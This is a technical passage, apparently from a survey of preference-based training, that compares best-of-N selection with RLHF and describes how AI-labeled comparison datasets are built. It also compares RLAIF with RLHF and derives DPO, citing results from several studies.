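Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, at four strengths of the KL penalty. J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than every REINFORCE run. This shows that the training was efficient, but it is weaker evidence of quality because the scores came from the reward model that both methods had optimized against.

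Amini and colleagues included best-of-N itself in their comparison. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and evaluated the results with a separate, larger reward model. Best-of-100 won at every sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied the outputs are). Their trained policy came closest, clearly beating PPO on raw scores at low temperatures and roughly matching it at high ones. But the gap between best-of-100 and the trained policy could be large. For one post about a couple stuck in a rut, the best-of-100 summary scored 9.18, the trained policy's 6.79, PPO's 4.59 and the original model's 3.08.

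AlpacaFarm provides a broader test because Dubois and colleagues ran it twice, once with language models supplying both the training comparisons and the final judgments, and once with people supplying both. The win rates are against Davinci003 on 805 instructions.

| Method | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
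| Best-of-N | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

Expert iteration, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, fine-tunes the policy on outputs that best-of-N selected. It kept 5.2 of the 8.3 points that best-of-N had gained with simulated feedback, but only 1.4 of 6.4 points with human feedback. Amini and colleagues likewise found that simply imitating the selected outputs gave a poor balance of reward and KL divergence. A policy can therefore fail to learn the selected distribution even when that distribution is a legitimate target in theory, and the choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

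PPO did better than best-of-N in both versions. With simulated feedback, the lead was about one standard error. With human feedback, it was 4.4 points, which is less than two standard errors of the difference. The safest conclusion is that PPO at least matched best-of-N while needing only one sample per query. It is unclear how many samples best-of-N used, since the main results give N as 1,024 but another table lists the human-feedback result as best-of-16.

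The source of the comparisons affected which method looked better. AlpacaFarm's standard simulation used 13 combinations of models and prompts as annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With these labels, as with human ones, too much optimization made the answers worse. Dubois and colleagues also tried a single GPT-4 prompt without added noise for both training and evaluation. Contrary to the human results, overoptimization disappeared and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, so a developer relying on that one judge would have chosen the wrong method.

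For training models that people will use, however, the consistent judge's feedback worked better than the noisy simulation's. When people evaluated the policies, PPO won 50% of the time when trained on the single GPT-4 prompt, 43% when trained on the noisy simulation, and 55% when trained on human comparisons.

Training can also produce outputs that selection almost never finds. In Bhatnagar's study, the trained image model solved 20 prompts that the original model had failed in 128 attempts, while the original model solved 3 that the trained model failed. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 10 of the 20. For those 10, training made a rare success common, whereas the original model would need more samples than anyone would draw for every user.

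### What training gives up

A trained policy has one reward model's preferences built into its weights, so switching to another reward model requires retraining, which best-of-N avoids. In the example above, a developer who updates the reward model every month needs more than 320,000 queries a month for training to be cheaper than best-of-N. A company that wants a different reward model for each customer has to make the same calculation for each customer.

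Many developers will want both training and selection at decoding time. They can train on preferences that are stable and common to all users, and use selection for other preferences or to improve answers to difficult queries. But a policy trained to give the best single sample is not necessarily the best one when a response is selected from several samples.

### Training when selection continues afterwards

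If best-of-4 sampling is used after training, a poor sample does little harm as long as one of the other three is good. The policy should therefore take more risks than one whose only sample goes straight to the user. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *InfAlign* as maximizing the win rate after selection, with a KL penalty. They prove that the ordinary RLHF objective still gives the right policy if developers transform the reward in a way that suits the decoding procedure.

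Their practical method first replaces each raw score with its quantile u among 100 reference outputs for the same prompt. For best-of-4, it then runs PPO with exp(10u) as the reward. Unlike log F, this reward rises fastest at high quantiles. Moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th raises it about 1,100 times as much as moving from the 10th to the 20th, so training pushes the model to produce excellent outputs some of the time.

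Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a closed Google model, with a larger PaLM-2 model as the judge. The method raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization compared with the best alternative. The judge agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smaller improvement in particular needs confirmation from human raters.

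The same approach can prepare a model for an attacker who keeps sampling until the model gives a harmful answer. The worst of N outputs matters in this case, so the reward should penalize the lowest quantiles most heavily. This reward raised the worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%.

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a related rule for weighting samples during training. For a policy that will be used with best-of-N, the rule weights each sample in proportion to pᴺ⁻¹, where p is the share of the policy's samples for that prompt that are worse. With N = 4 and answers that are either right or wrong, a correct sample has a relative weight of 0.9³ = 0.73 if the policy gets 10% of its samples right, but only 0.1³ = 0.001 if it gets 90% right. At 90%, best-of-4 with a reliable selector already solves the question 99.99% of the time, so further training on it would add almost nothing.

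*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes another advantage of training with selection in place, which is that the reward used for training can differ from the score used for selection. A developer could select answers with a reward model that takes little compute but train on whether the selected answer was correct. The policy would then learn to avoid outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

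Even with these results, if selecting outputs at decoding time works, that is a reason to train the model, but the right training objective depends on whether selection will continue after training.

### What the reward model has to get right

If training reproduced best-of-N exactly, users would see the same outputs in the same proportions, including those the reward model overrates. Training would therefore need nothing more from the reward model than best-of-N does. A successful trial of best-of-N would be good evidence that training to match it at the same N would succeed on similar prompts.

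Best-of-N uses only the order of scores within a prompt, whereas ordinary RLHF, which runs PPO on raw scores, also uses their size. The same improvement in rank can therefore earn very different rewards on different prompts. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 outputs for each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied considerably from prompt to prompt. Replacing raw scores with quantiles removes this problem, and GRPO reduces it by comparing outputs within groups. In their experiments, PPO with quantile rewards and GRPO came similarly close to the win rates of best-of-N at the same KL divergence.

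Answers that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts can also become common during a long training run. A best-of-16 trial provides little evidence about how the reward model scores such answers, so the argument for training assumes that the scores remain informative as the policy changes. Developers can test this assumption during training by having people rate new outputs or by checking the answers.

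## How language models produce preference comparisons

A reward model can only learn what its comparisons contain, whether developers use it to select outputs or to train a language model. When a language model supplies the labels, developers usually choose a prompt, sample two or more outputs, have a judge (a language model prompted to compare or score outputs) assess them, and use the verdicts to mark outputs as chosen or rejected. In some methods, developers skip the judge and decide in advance which output will count as better.

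### From a prompt to a pair

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, an early open dataset whose design many later ones follow. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored each model's answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

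One prompt asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The answers received these marks for instruction following:

| Model | Answer in brief | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Morning or afternoon | 3 |
| GPT-4 | With a meal containing healthy fats, perhaps in the morning | 4 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | Four guidelines on time of day, sun, meals and routine | 5 |
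| UltraLM-13B | Morning or early afternoon, with notes on sunlight, dosage and medication | 5 |

Four answers form six pairs, and on these marks five pairs have a winner and one is a tie. One of the comparisons contains the prompt, the LLaMA2 answer as chosen and the Falcon answer as rejected. To train their reward model, Cui and colleagues first averaged each answer's marks over the four aspects. The whole dataset gave 340,025 comparisons out of 383,802 possible pairs.

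The two answers with top marks were also the two longest, and GPT-4 gave lack of detail as its reason for scoring the other two lower. This item alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 rewarded useful information or just length.

### Scores or pairwise verdicts

A judge can score each output or compare outputs two at a time. Scoring takes fewer judgments, since comparing every pair requires six for four outputs and 21 for seven. But scores on a five-point scale often tie, and a judge may apply a different standard from one request to the next. Cui and colleagues therefore put all four outputs in one request and defined each score in writing. For instruction following, a 3 meant that the output met either the goal or the restrictions but neglected the other, or deviated slightly from both.

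They also collected a second set of scores, for which GPT-4 saw one answer at a time and gave it one overall score. They trained one reward model on each set, mixed with the same human-labeled data. On three sets of human comparisons, the two models' accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. On the fourth, which covers answers written with the help of web search, the model trained on separate aspect scores reached 65.2% and the model trained on overall scores reached 62.0%. This difference could come from splitting quality into aspects or from showing the answers side by side, since the two sets of scores differed in both.

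Pairwise comparisons don't need a stable scale, but they are prone to position bias, a tendency to favor an output because of where it appears in the request. Cui and colleagues measured this in SteamSHP, an open reward model that reads two answers together. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, it picked the human-preferred answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first, but only 38.8% when it came second. Overall, it therefore picked the first answer about two-thirds of the time.

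Developers usually correct for the effect of answer order by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the results. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a much weaker preference than the first result alone. Developers can also discard pairs where the judge picks a different answer after the swap. Both methods double the number of requests, and neither removes a bias that doesn't depend on order, such as a preference for long answers.

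To test how well AI labels match people's, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while any two students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 predicted one person's verdict about as well as another person would.

Average win rates can hide differences between judges on particular sets of prompts. In a subset of 266 pairs comparing Cui and colleagues' trained model with OpenAI models, people gave the trained model 68.1% wins on one set of prompts and 46.3% on another, while GPT-4 gave it 57.1% and 61.0%. On reasoning tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model more losses than people did, and when an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were close to people's verdicts. Judges can also produce noticeably different labels from the same written criteria. Claude 3 Sonnet,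 given the same instructions as GPT-4, gave the trained model 76.1% wins on average, compared with 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from people.

### Which outputs to compare

Developers can sample the outputs for comparison from the policy they intend to train or from other models. The policy's own outputs contain the mistakes it makes and resemble what the reward model will later score. But two samples from one model are often close in quality, which makes them hard to rank. A pool of models gives a wider range of quality and can include answers better than any the policy would write.

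A pool of models creates a different problem if the best models share a recognizable style, because a reward model can learn the style instead of the quality. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by including several sizes of the same model family. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat models write in a similar style, so that style appears in both good and bad answers.

With more than two candidates, someone also has to decide which ones to pair. Common rules pair the best candidate with the worst, or with a random one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model would learn from unlimited data of this sort if the judge always identified the best of N candidates. The answer is simplest when the rejected output is a fresh sample. The learned reward is then the logarithm of how much more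 often an output appears as chosen than as rejected. If no single output is very likely, this is approximately

r(x, y) = (N − 1) · log F(y) + a constant,

where F(y) is again the share of sampled outputs that score below y. This is the same log-rank reward that makes RLHF equivalent to best-of-N. The learned reward puts outputs in the right order, but the gaps between scores depend on N and on which models wrote the candidates. The gap between an output at the 90th percentile and one at the median, for example, is five times as large with N = 16 as with N = 4, although the outputs are the same. When the chosen and rejected outputs come from the same N candidates, as in practice, no exact formula holds, but the learned gaps approach those of the simplified case as N grows.

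A larger N makes each comparison clearer but narrows what the dataset covers. The best of four candidates falls below the 75th percentile 32% of the time, while the best of 16 does so only 1% of the time. Best-of-16 pairs therefore include almost no comparisons between two middling outputs. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating outputs is the bottleneck. The learned gap between two outputs grows with the share of candidates ranked between them, so they also recommend choosing the candidate models so that many outputs fall between the quality levels the reward model must distinguish.

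### Larger judged datasets

Nectar, an open dataset from 2023, has seven answers for each of about 183,000 prompts. GPT-4 ranked the seven answers, and each ranking yields 21 pairs, for a total of 3.8 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. If GPT-4 ranks the worst answer first, all six pairs that contain it get the wrong label.

The Allen Institute for AI used a method close to UltraFeedback's for two fully open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, with GPT-4o rating answers on the same four aspects. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the Tülu 3 version, which uses strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more, to answer 271,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen output, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected output. GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000, which is little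 compared with human labeling at that scale. But the method relies on models much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter policy it trains, both to write and to judge the answers.

### Settling the label first

Developers can choose the preference label first and then generate outputs to match it, instead of asking a judge to compare two finished outputs. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several such methods. One of them, RLCD, gives the model two opposing prompts, such as one asking for a helpful answer and one asking for an unhelpful answer, and labels the outputs according to their prompts.

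RMBoost samples one answer, picks a preference label, and instructs the model to write a second answer that matches the label by being better or worse than the first on named aspects. In one example, the model is told to rewrite a summary so that it covers less of the source text and is less accurate. This works because language models are better at following an instruction to make a text better or worse than at weighing several aspects of two texts at once.

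RMBoost's labels are cleaner, but the second answer is less natural because the model would rarely have written it unprompted. Shen and colleagues used PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 to generate comparisons for question answering, general instructions and summarization. Reward models trained on RMBoost's comparisons predicted preferences more accurately than those trained with the other synthetic methods in the study. The approach is riskier when the altered answers look very different from ordinary ones, because a reward model could learn to detect flaws added on purpose and still miss the mistakes a policy makes by itself.

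Critique and revision also produces preference pairs, without requiring a model to compare two answers. A model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer under a written principle, and rewrites it. The revision becomes the chosen output and the first answer the rejected one. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had used such revisions as SFT data before the stage in which the model labeled comparisons. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used an open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to write the answers, critiques and revisions, and released the resulting preference data. Anyone can rerun the procedure with different principles to produce a different dataset.

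This method doesn't need a model stronger than the one being trained, but it assumes that every revision is an improvement. If the critique misses the problem, or the revision adds an apology but leaves the harmful content in place, the method still labels the revision as better.

### Delta learning

In delta learning, the preference label depends only on which model wrote each output. For every prompt, a stronger model writes the chosen output and a weaker one writes the rejected output. ALMoST, an earlier method, trained reward models on the same assumption that the stronger model's output is better. Geng and colleagues went further, claiming that the gap in quality between two outputs can improve a policy even when the chosen output is no better than what the policy already writes.

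The first test of this used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training data | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

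Training the model to imitate answers with three headings moved it toward using three, but training it on comparisons made it favor more headings in general. It then turned almost every word into a heading, which went far beyond anything in the data. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can exaggerate whatever distinguishes the chosen outputs from the rejected ones.

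Geng and colleagues then replaced the judged comparisons in the Tülu 3 recipe, keeping the same prompts and starting policy. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen outputs and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. The 3B model was about as capable as the starting policy, averaging 57.5 on 11 benchmarks compared with the policy's 57.2. After DPO on these pairs, the policy averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 after DPO on the original Tülu 3 data. Generating the outputs took about 6% of the original compute and didn't require a judge.

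The larger model does not always write the better answer. GPT-4o labeled the same pairs and agreed with the size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, so using GPT-4o as the judge had no overall benefit for this pair of models.

Training on comparisons between a stronger and a weaker model's outputs does not always improve the policy, even when the labels are correct. Geng and colleagues trained policies on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The benefit grew with the average difference in GPT-4o's scores for the paired outputs until the difference reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings, the 72-billion-parameter model over the 32- and 14-billion-parameter ones, made the policy worse. In both cases, the rejected outputs were much better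 than the policy's own, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught the policy to avoid good behavior.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Each model is a direction, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels over another's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. If the preferred teacher is more accurate, this difference points partly toward the correct direction, even when both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' remaining errors could still push the student the wrong way, but in a space with many dimensions they are usually almost unrelated to the student's own errors, so the student improves with high probability if training stops in time.

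### How Olmo 3 combines the two approaches

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning in its next model family, partly because it lacked a varied pool of reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that few open models revealed their reasoning. Qwen3 32B did, but further SFT on its outputs made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. The developers got a useful signal by pairing the same kind of output with output from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The resulting dataset for Olmo 3 Think covers 200,000 prompts on topics including chat, math, code, science and safety. They filtered the chosen outputs but not the rejected ones, reasoning that even a wrong answer may provide a useful contrast.

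Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, did have a varied pool. The developers combined delta pairs with pairs labeled by a GPT judge and found that the two complemented each other. They also included 10,000 prompts for multi-turn conversations and took steps to reduce the preference for long answers that such data often contains.

### What a fixed pair of models gives away

If one model writes every chosen output and another every rejected output, any habit that differs between them helps predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, express this in a short formula. Suppose a share p_c of the chosen outputs and a share p_r of the rejected outputs have some feature, such as bullet points. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it did not distinguish the two outputs, would identify the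 chosen one with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|.

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, a reward model can match 75% of the preference labels by picking the answer with bullet points and guessing when both or neither have them. This is true whether or not bullet points make an answer better. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the new pairs follow the same pattern. When the answers come from a pool of models, each model's answers are chosen for some prompts and rejected for others, so the effects of style partly cancel out. Features that better models generally share, such as longer answers, don't cancel out.

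Curci and colleagues regenerated the answers in the preference data for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, using several fixed pairs of models. In the original judged data, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of comparisons. It was longer in 82% when Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, and in 87% for Gemma 2 27B over 9B. Pairs of OLMo 2 models showed no such difference in length, but their formatting still differed. On grade-school math questions, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text and hash marks separated chosen from rejected answers with a score of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance.

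In experiments by Curci and colleagues, DPO on the original data raised the OLMo 2 1B model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues, who had found that a delta pair matched the judged OLMo 2 data when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model. Curci and colleagues used different generators and mostly different starting policies, and they did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best before, so it is still unclear when a fixed pair is enough.

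Curci and colleagues' main comparison also replaced the outputs and the judge's labels at the same time. To separate the two effects, they built a dataset of outputs from nine models and used the models' benchmark results instead of a judge to choose the preferred output. Three of four policies improved more with this dataset than with fixed pairs, but much less than with judged data. Variety in the outputs therefore explains part of the difference. They did not remove the stylistic clues and retrain, so the evidence that policies learned those clues instead of quality is indirect.

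### Human labels and mixed curation

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, one of the largest recent open collections of human preferences, has about 40,000 comparisons, roughly a hundredth as many as Nectar. Human labels are too expensive to collect at the scale of AI-labeled datasets, but they can help decide which AI-labeled comparisons to keep. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model family that did well in the best-of-256 test on math problems, people carefully checked a small set of comparisons, and language models used their verdicts to guide the filtering and relabeling of tens of millions more.

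Larger datasets don't necessarily have more accurate labels. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., November 2025) checked five open datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 data and an earlier version of HelpSteer, the reward model scored the chosen output higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Its scores matched the labels more often in the fifth, a code dataset, where a missing feature or a syntax error makes the worse output easier to recognize.

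The remaining 20–30% are not all labeling errors, because the reward model also makes mistakes and human labelers often disagree with each other at a similar rate. Many HelpSteer pairs received nearly equal scores, so their order may have been close to arbitrary. A Llama 3.3 70B judge rated about a third of HelpSteer's prompts average or poor, whereas it rated more than three-quarters of the prompts in each of the other datasets good or excellent. HelpSteer produced smaller gains in training than UltraFeedback, but this doesn't show that human labels are worse than AI labels, because HelpSteer is also smaller and has different prompts.

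Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets into one they call UltraMix. They kept comparisons that had well-written prompts and labels that matched the reward model's ranking, and removed duplicates. This first version raised the average benchmark score slightly but did worse than the Tülu 3 data on code and instruction following, because the filters had removed too many useful examples. Adding 20,000 comparisons, mostly about math and code, fixed this.

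The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 comparisons, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 data, and gave better average results on all eight models tested. A Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 56.0 over 14 benchmarks after DPO on UltraMix, compared with 54.0 after DPO on the Tülu 3 data and 50.1 before DPO. Since UltraMix also changed the mix of prompts, the improvement cannot be credited to cleaner labels alone. In separate tests, filtering by prompt quality, task or reward model score alone worked less well than combining all three.

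## Training on comparisons with and without a separate reward model

Developers can train a policy on comparisons in several ways. The method closest to decoding-time selection runs best-of-N on the training prompts and trains the policy to imitate the winning outputs. Reinforcement learning with a reward model differs more from decoding-time selection because the policy also learns from the losing outputs. DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model, and its online variant, like reinforcement learning, uses fresh samples from the policy.

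### Imitating the winners

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, called expert iteration in the AlpacaFarm comparison, uses SFT to train the policy on the outputs that best-of-N selects. If four answers score 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.9, as in the earlier example, the policy learns to imitate the second. Developers can generate and score all the outputs before training starts, so they don't need reinforcement learning software.

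Meta used this method in 2023 for Llama 2-Chat, an open model, with reward models trained on human comparisons. Meta trained five successive versions as new comparisons arrived. It used only rejection sampling until the fourth, then added PPO as a further stage. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates. The smaller models were trained on its highest-scoring outputs, so they also learned from a stronger model.

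At first, Meta trained each version only on outputs from the previous one. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best outputs from all earlier versions to the training data, which largely solved the problem.

Imitation ignores much of what the reward model measures. In the example, the answer that scored 0.9 has no more influence than the one that scored −0.4, and the policy learns nothing about what to avoid. If all four answers are bad, the policy imitates the least bad one. This may partly explain why imitation kept so little of the gain from best-of-N in AlpacaFarm.

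### One update with reinforcement learning

In the standard RLAIF pipeline, a judge labels comparisons, a reward model trains on the labels, and PPO or GRPO trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The labeling is complete before reinforcement learning begins. From then on, the reward model, which is usually much smaller than the judge, scores every new output.

Suppose the policy has trained for a while and generates the same four answers. A common way to apply the KL penalty, here with β = 0.1, is to subtract 0.1 · log(π/π_ref) from each answer's reward. Averaged over many samples, the amount subtracted equals β times the KL divergence.

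| Answer | Reward | Probability relative to the reference policy | Penalty | Reward after penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 times | 0 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 55 times | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.35 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.37 times | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.7 times | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.45 |

The baseline is the average reward after the penalty, 0.35, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. The update raises the probability of every token in answers 2 and 4 and lowers it for answers 1 and 3, in proportion to the advantage. Answer 2 has the highest score, but the policy already produces it much more often than the reference policy does, so the update favors answer 4 more strongly.

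Without a baseline, the update would make answer 1 more likely because its reward is positive, even though the answer is worse than average. Such errors cancel out over many samples, but they make each update noisy. Subtracting the baseline removes much of this noise, as well as the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

The original GRPO differs in two details. It puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The raw rewards here have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.59, which gives advantages of −0.42, 1.09, −1.43 and 0.76.

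PPO gets its baseline from the value function instead, so it can learn from a single output per prompt. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes a recipe in which the reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, and the value function starts as a copy of the reward model. PPO then uses four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function.

Generating new outputs at every step also takes time. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, each PPO iteration took about 330 seconds, so a run of 400 iterations took about 37 hours.

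### Comparing AI labels with human labels

Constitutional AI combined human and AI labels, so it did not show whether AI labels could replace human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) tested this by running the same pipeline twice on the same outputs, once with each kind of label. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and giving harmless ones.

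Lee and colleagues used two Google models, PaLM 2 Large as the labeler and PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the policy. For each pair of outputs, the labeler gave probabilities for the answers "1" and "2". It wrote out its reasoning first on summaries and helpful dialogue, while on harmlessness its prompt included two worked examples instead. Lee and colleagues repeated this with the two outputs swapped and averaged the results. The labels agreed with human preferences on summaries 78% of the time. Asking for reasoning increased agreement for summaries, but adding worked examples did not, and with eight examples agreement fell to about 70%.

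They trained the reward model on the labeler's probabilities. If the labeler gives the first output a 60% chance of being better, the loss is lowest when its score exceeds the second's by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With an all-or-nothing label, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. They then trained the policy using REINFORCE with a KL penalty, and used a learned value function as the baseline.

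Human evaluators ranked the outputs of the trained policies without knowing the results of training. These policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, about 160 characters compared with 132. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated the win rates for outputs of equal length, shown in parentheses.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
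| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

No difference between RLAIF and RLHF in the uncorrected figures was statistically significant. On the harmlessness task, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. The human labels for this task came from an older Anthropic dataset, so some of RLAIF's lead may come from differences between Anthropic's instructions and those given to the evaluators.

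AI labels produced equally good policies, even though the reward models trained on them were less accurate. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels was right 74.2% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 79.3%. This test favors the model trained on human labels, because the held-out comparisons came from the same source as its training data.

Lee and colleagues also tried an AI labeler of the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and in 56% of pairs it chose the summary in the same position after the two were swapped. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the policy trained with the large labeler. A weak labeler can therefore provide a useful training signal when its errors partly average out over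 many comparisons.

A further variant, direct RLAIF, skips the reward model. A language model acting as judge assigns probabilities to the scores 1 to 10 for each new output, and the weighted average, rescaled to between −1 and 1, becomes the reward. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time. They also preferred them 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length, to summaries from a policy trained with a reward model on preferences from a labeler of the same size. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy had identical weights, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time.

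Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF works better partly because the judge, unlike a reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs, doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. The drawback is that a language model must judge every output during training.

On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLHF nor RLAIF clearly improved on the SFT model at equal length. Combining human and AI labels for summaries did no better than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also chose which checkpoint of each policy to evaluate using a language model's judgments and their own inspection of about a dozen examples, so even the RLHF result involved some AI feedback. The models were not open, since outsiders could use PaLM 2 through Google's cloud service but could not download its weights, and Google could change the models behind the service.

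### Starling-7B

Zhu, Frick and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley released *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, an early open example of the full pipeline, in November 2023. They started from OpenChat 3.5, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral 7B, and trained it with a reward model fitted to GPT-4's rankings in Nectar.

The reward model was built from Llama 2-Chat 7B and trained on whole rankings of seven answers. The loss treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the top answer is chosen from all seven, the next from the remaining six, and so on. At each stage, the probability of choosing an answer is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the answers that remain. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

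The reinforcement learning stage used advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), which replaces PPO's clipped objective with a squared-error loss based on estimated advantages. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09. The AlpacaEval score, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to Davinci003's on 805 prompts, rose from 88.5% to 92.0%.

GPT-4 provided the training rankings and graded both benchmarks, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences. Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* that the reward model probably shares those preferences, including for longer answers and certain formats. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that doesn't use a judge, the score fell from 64.3 to 63.9. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the researchers found that RLAIF mainly improved helpfulness and safety,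 while knowledge, math and coding stayed the same or got slightly worse.

The team released the rankings, the reward model and the policy, so others could reuse each part of the pipeline separately.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the solution of the RLHF objective,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

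r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and β · log Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains is

r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) = β · log(π*(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β · log(π*(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)).

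DPO inserts this difference into the ordinary reward model loss and replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β · log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x))).

The formula no longer contains a separate reward model. The policy itself supplies the scores as β · log(π/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model.

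Before training, π equals π_ref, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is log 2 = 0.69. Suppose training doubles the chosen output's probability and halves the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, the difference in implicit rewards is 0.1 · log 4 = 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. For a difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that the chosen output wins, the ratio of the two probabilities must grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. In outputs of 200 tokens, this requires a change of only about 0.05 nats per token.

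The update weights each comparison by how wrong the policy still is about it. If the rejected output's implicit reward is higher by 3, the weight is σ(3) = 0.95, and if the chosen output's is higher by 3, the weight is σ(−3) = 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could cause the model to degenerate.

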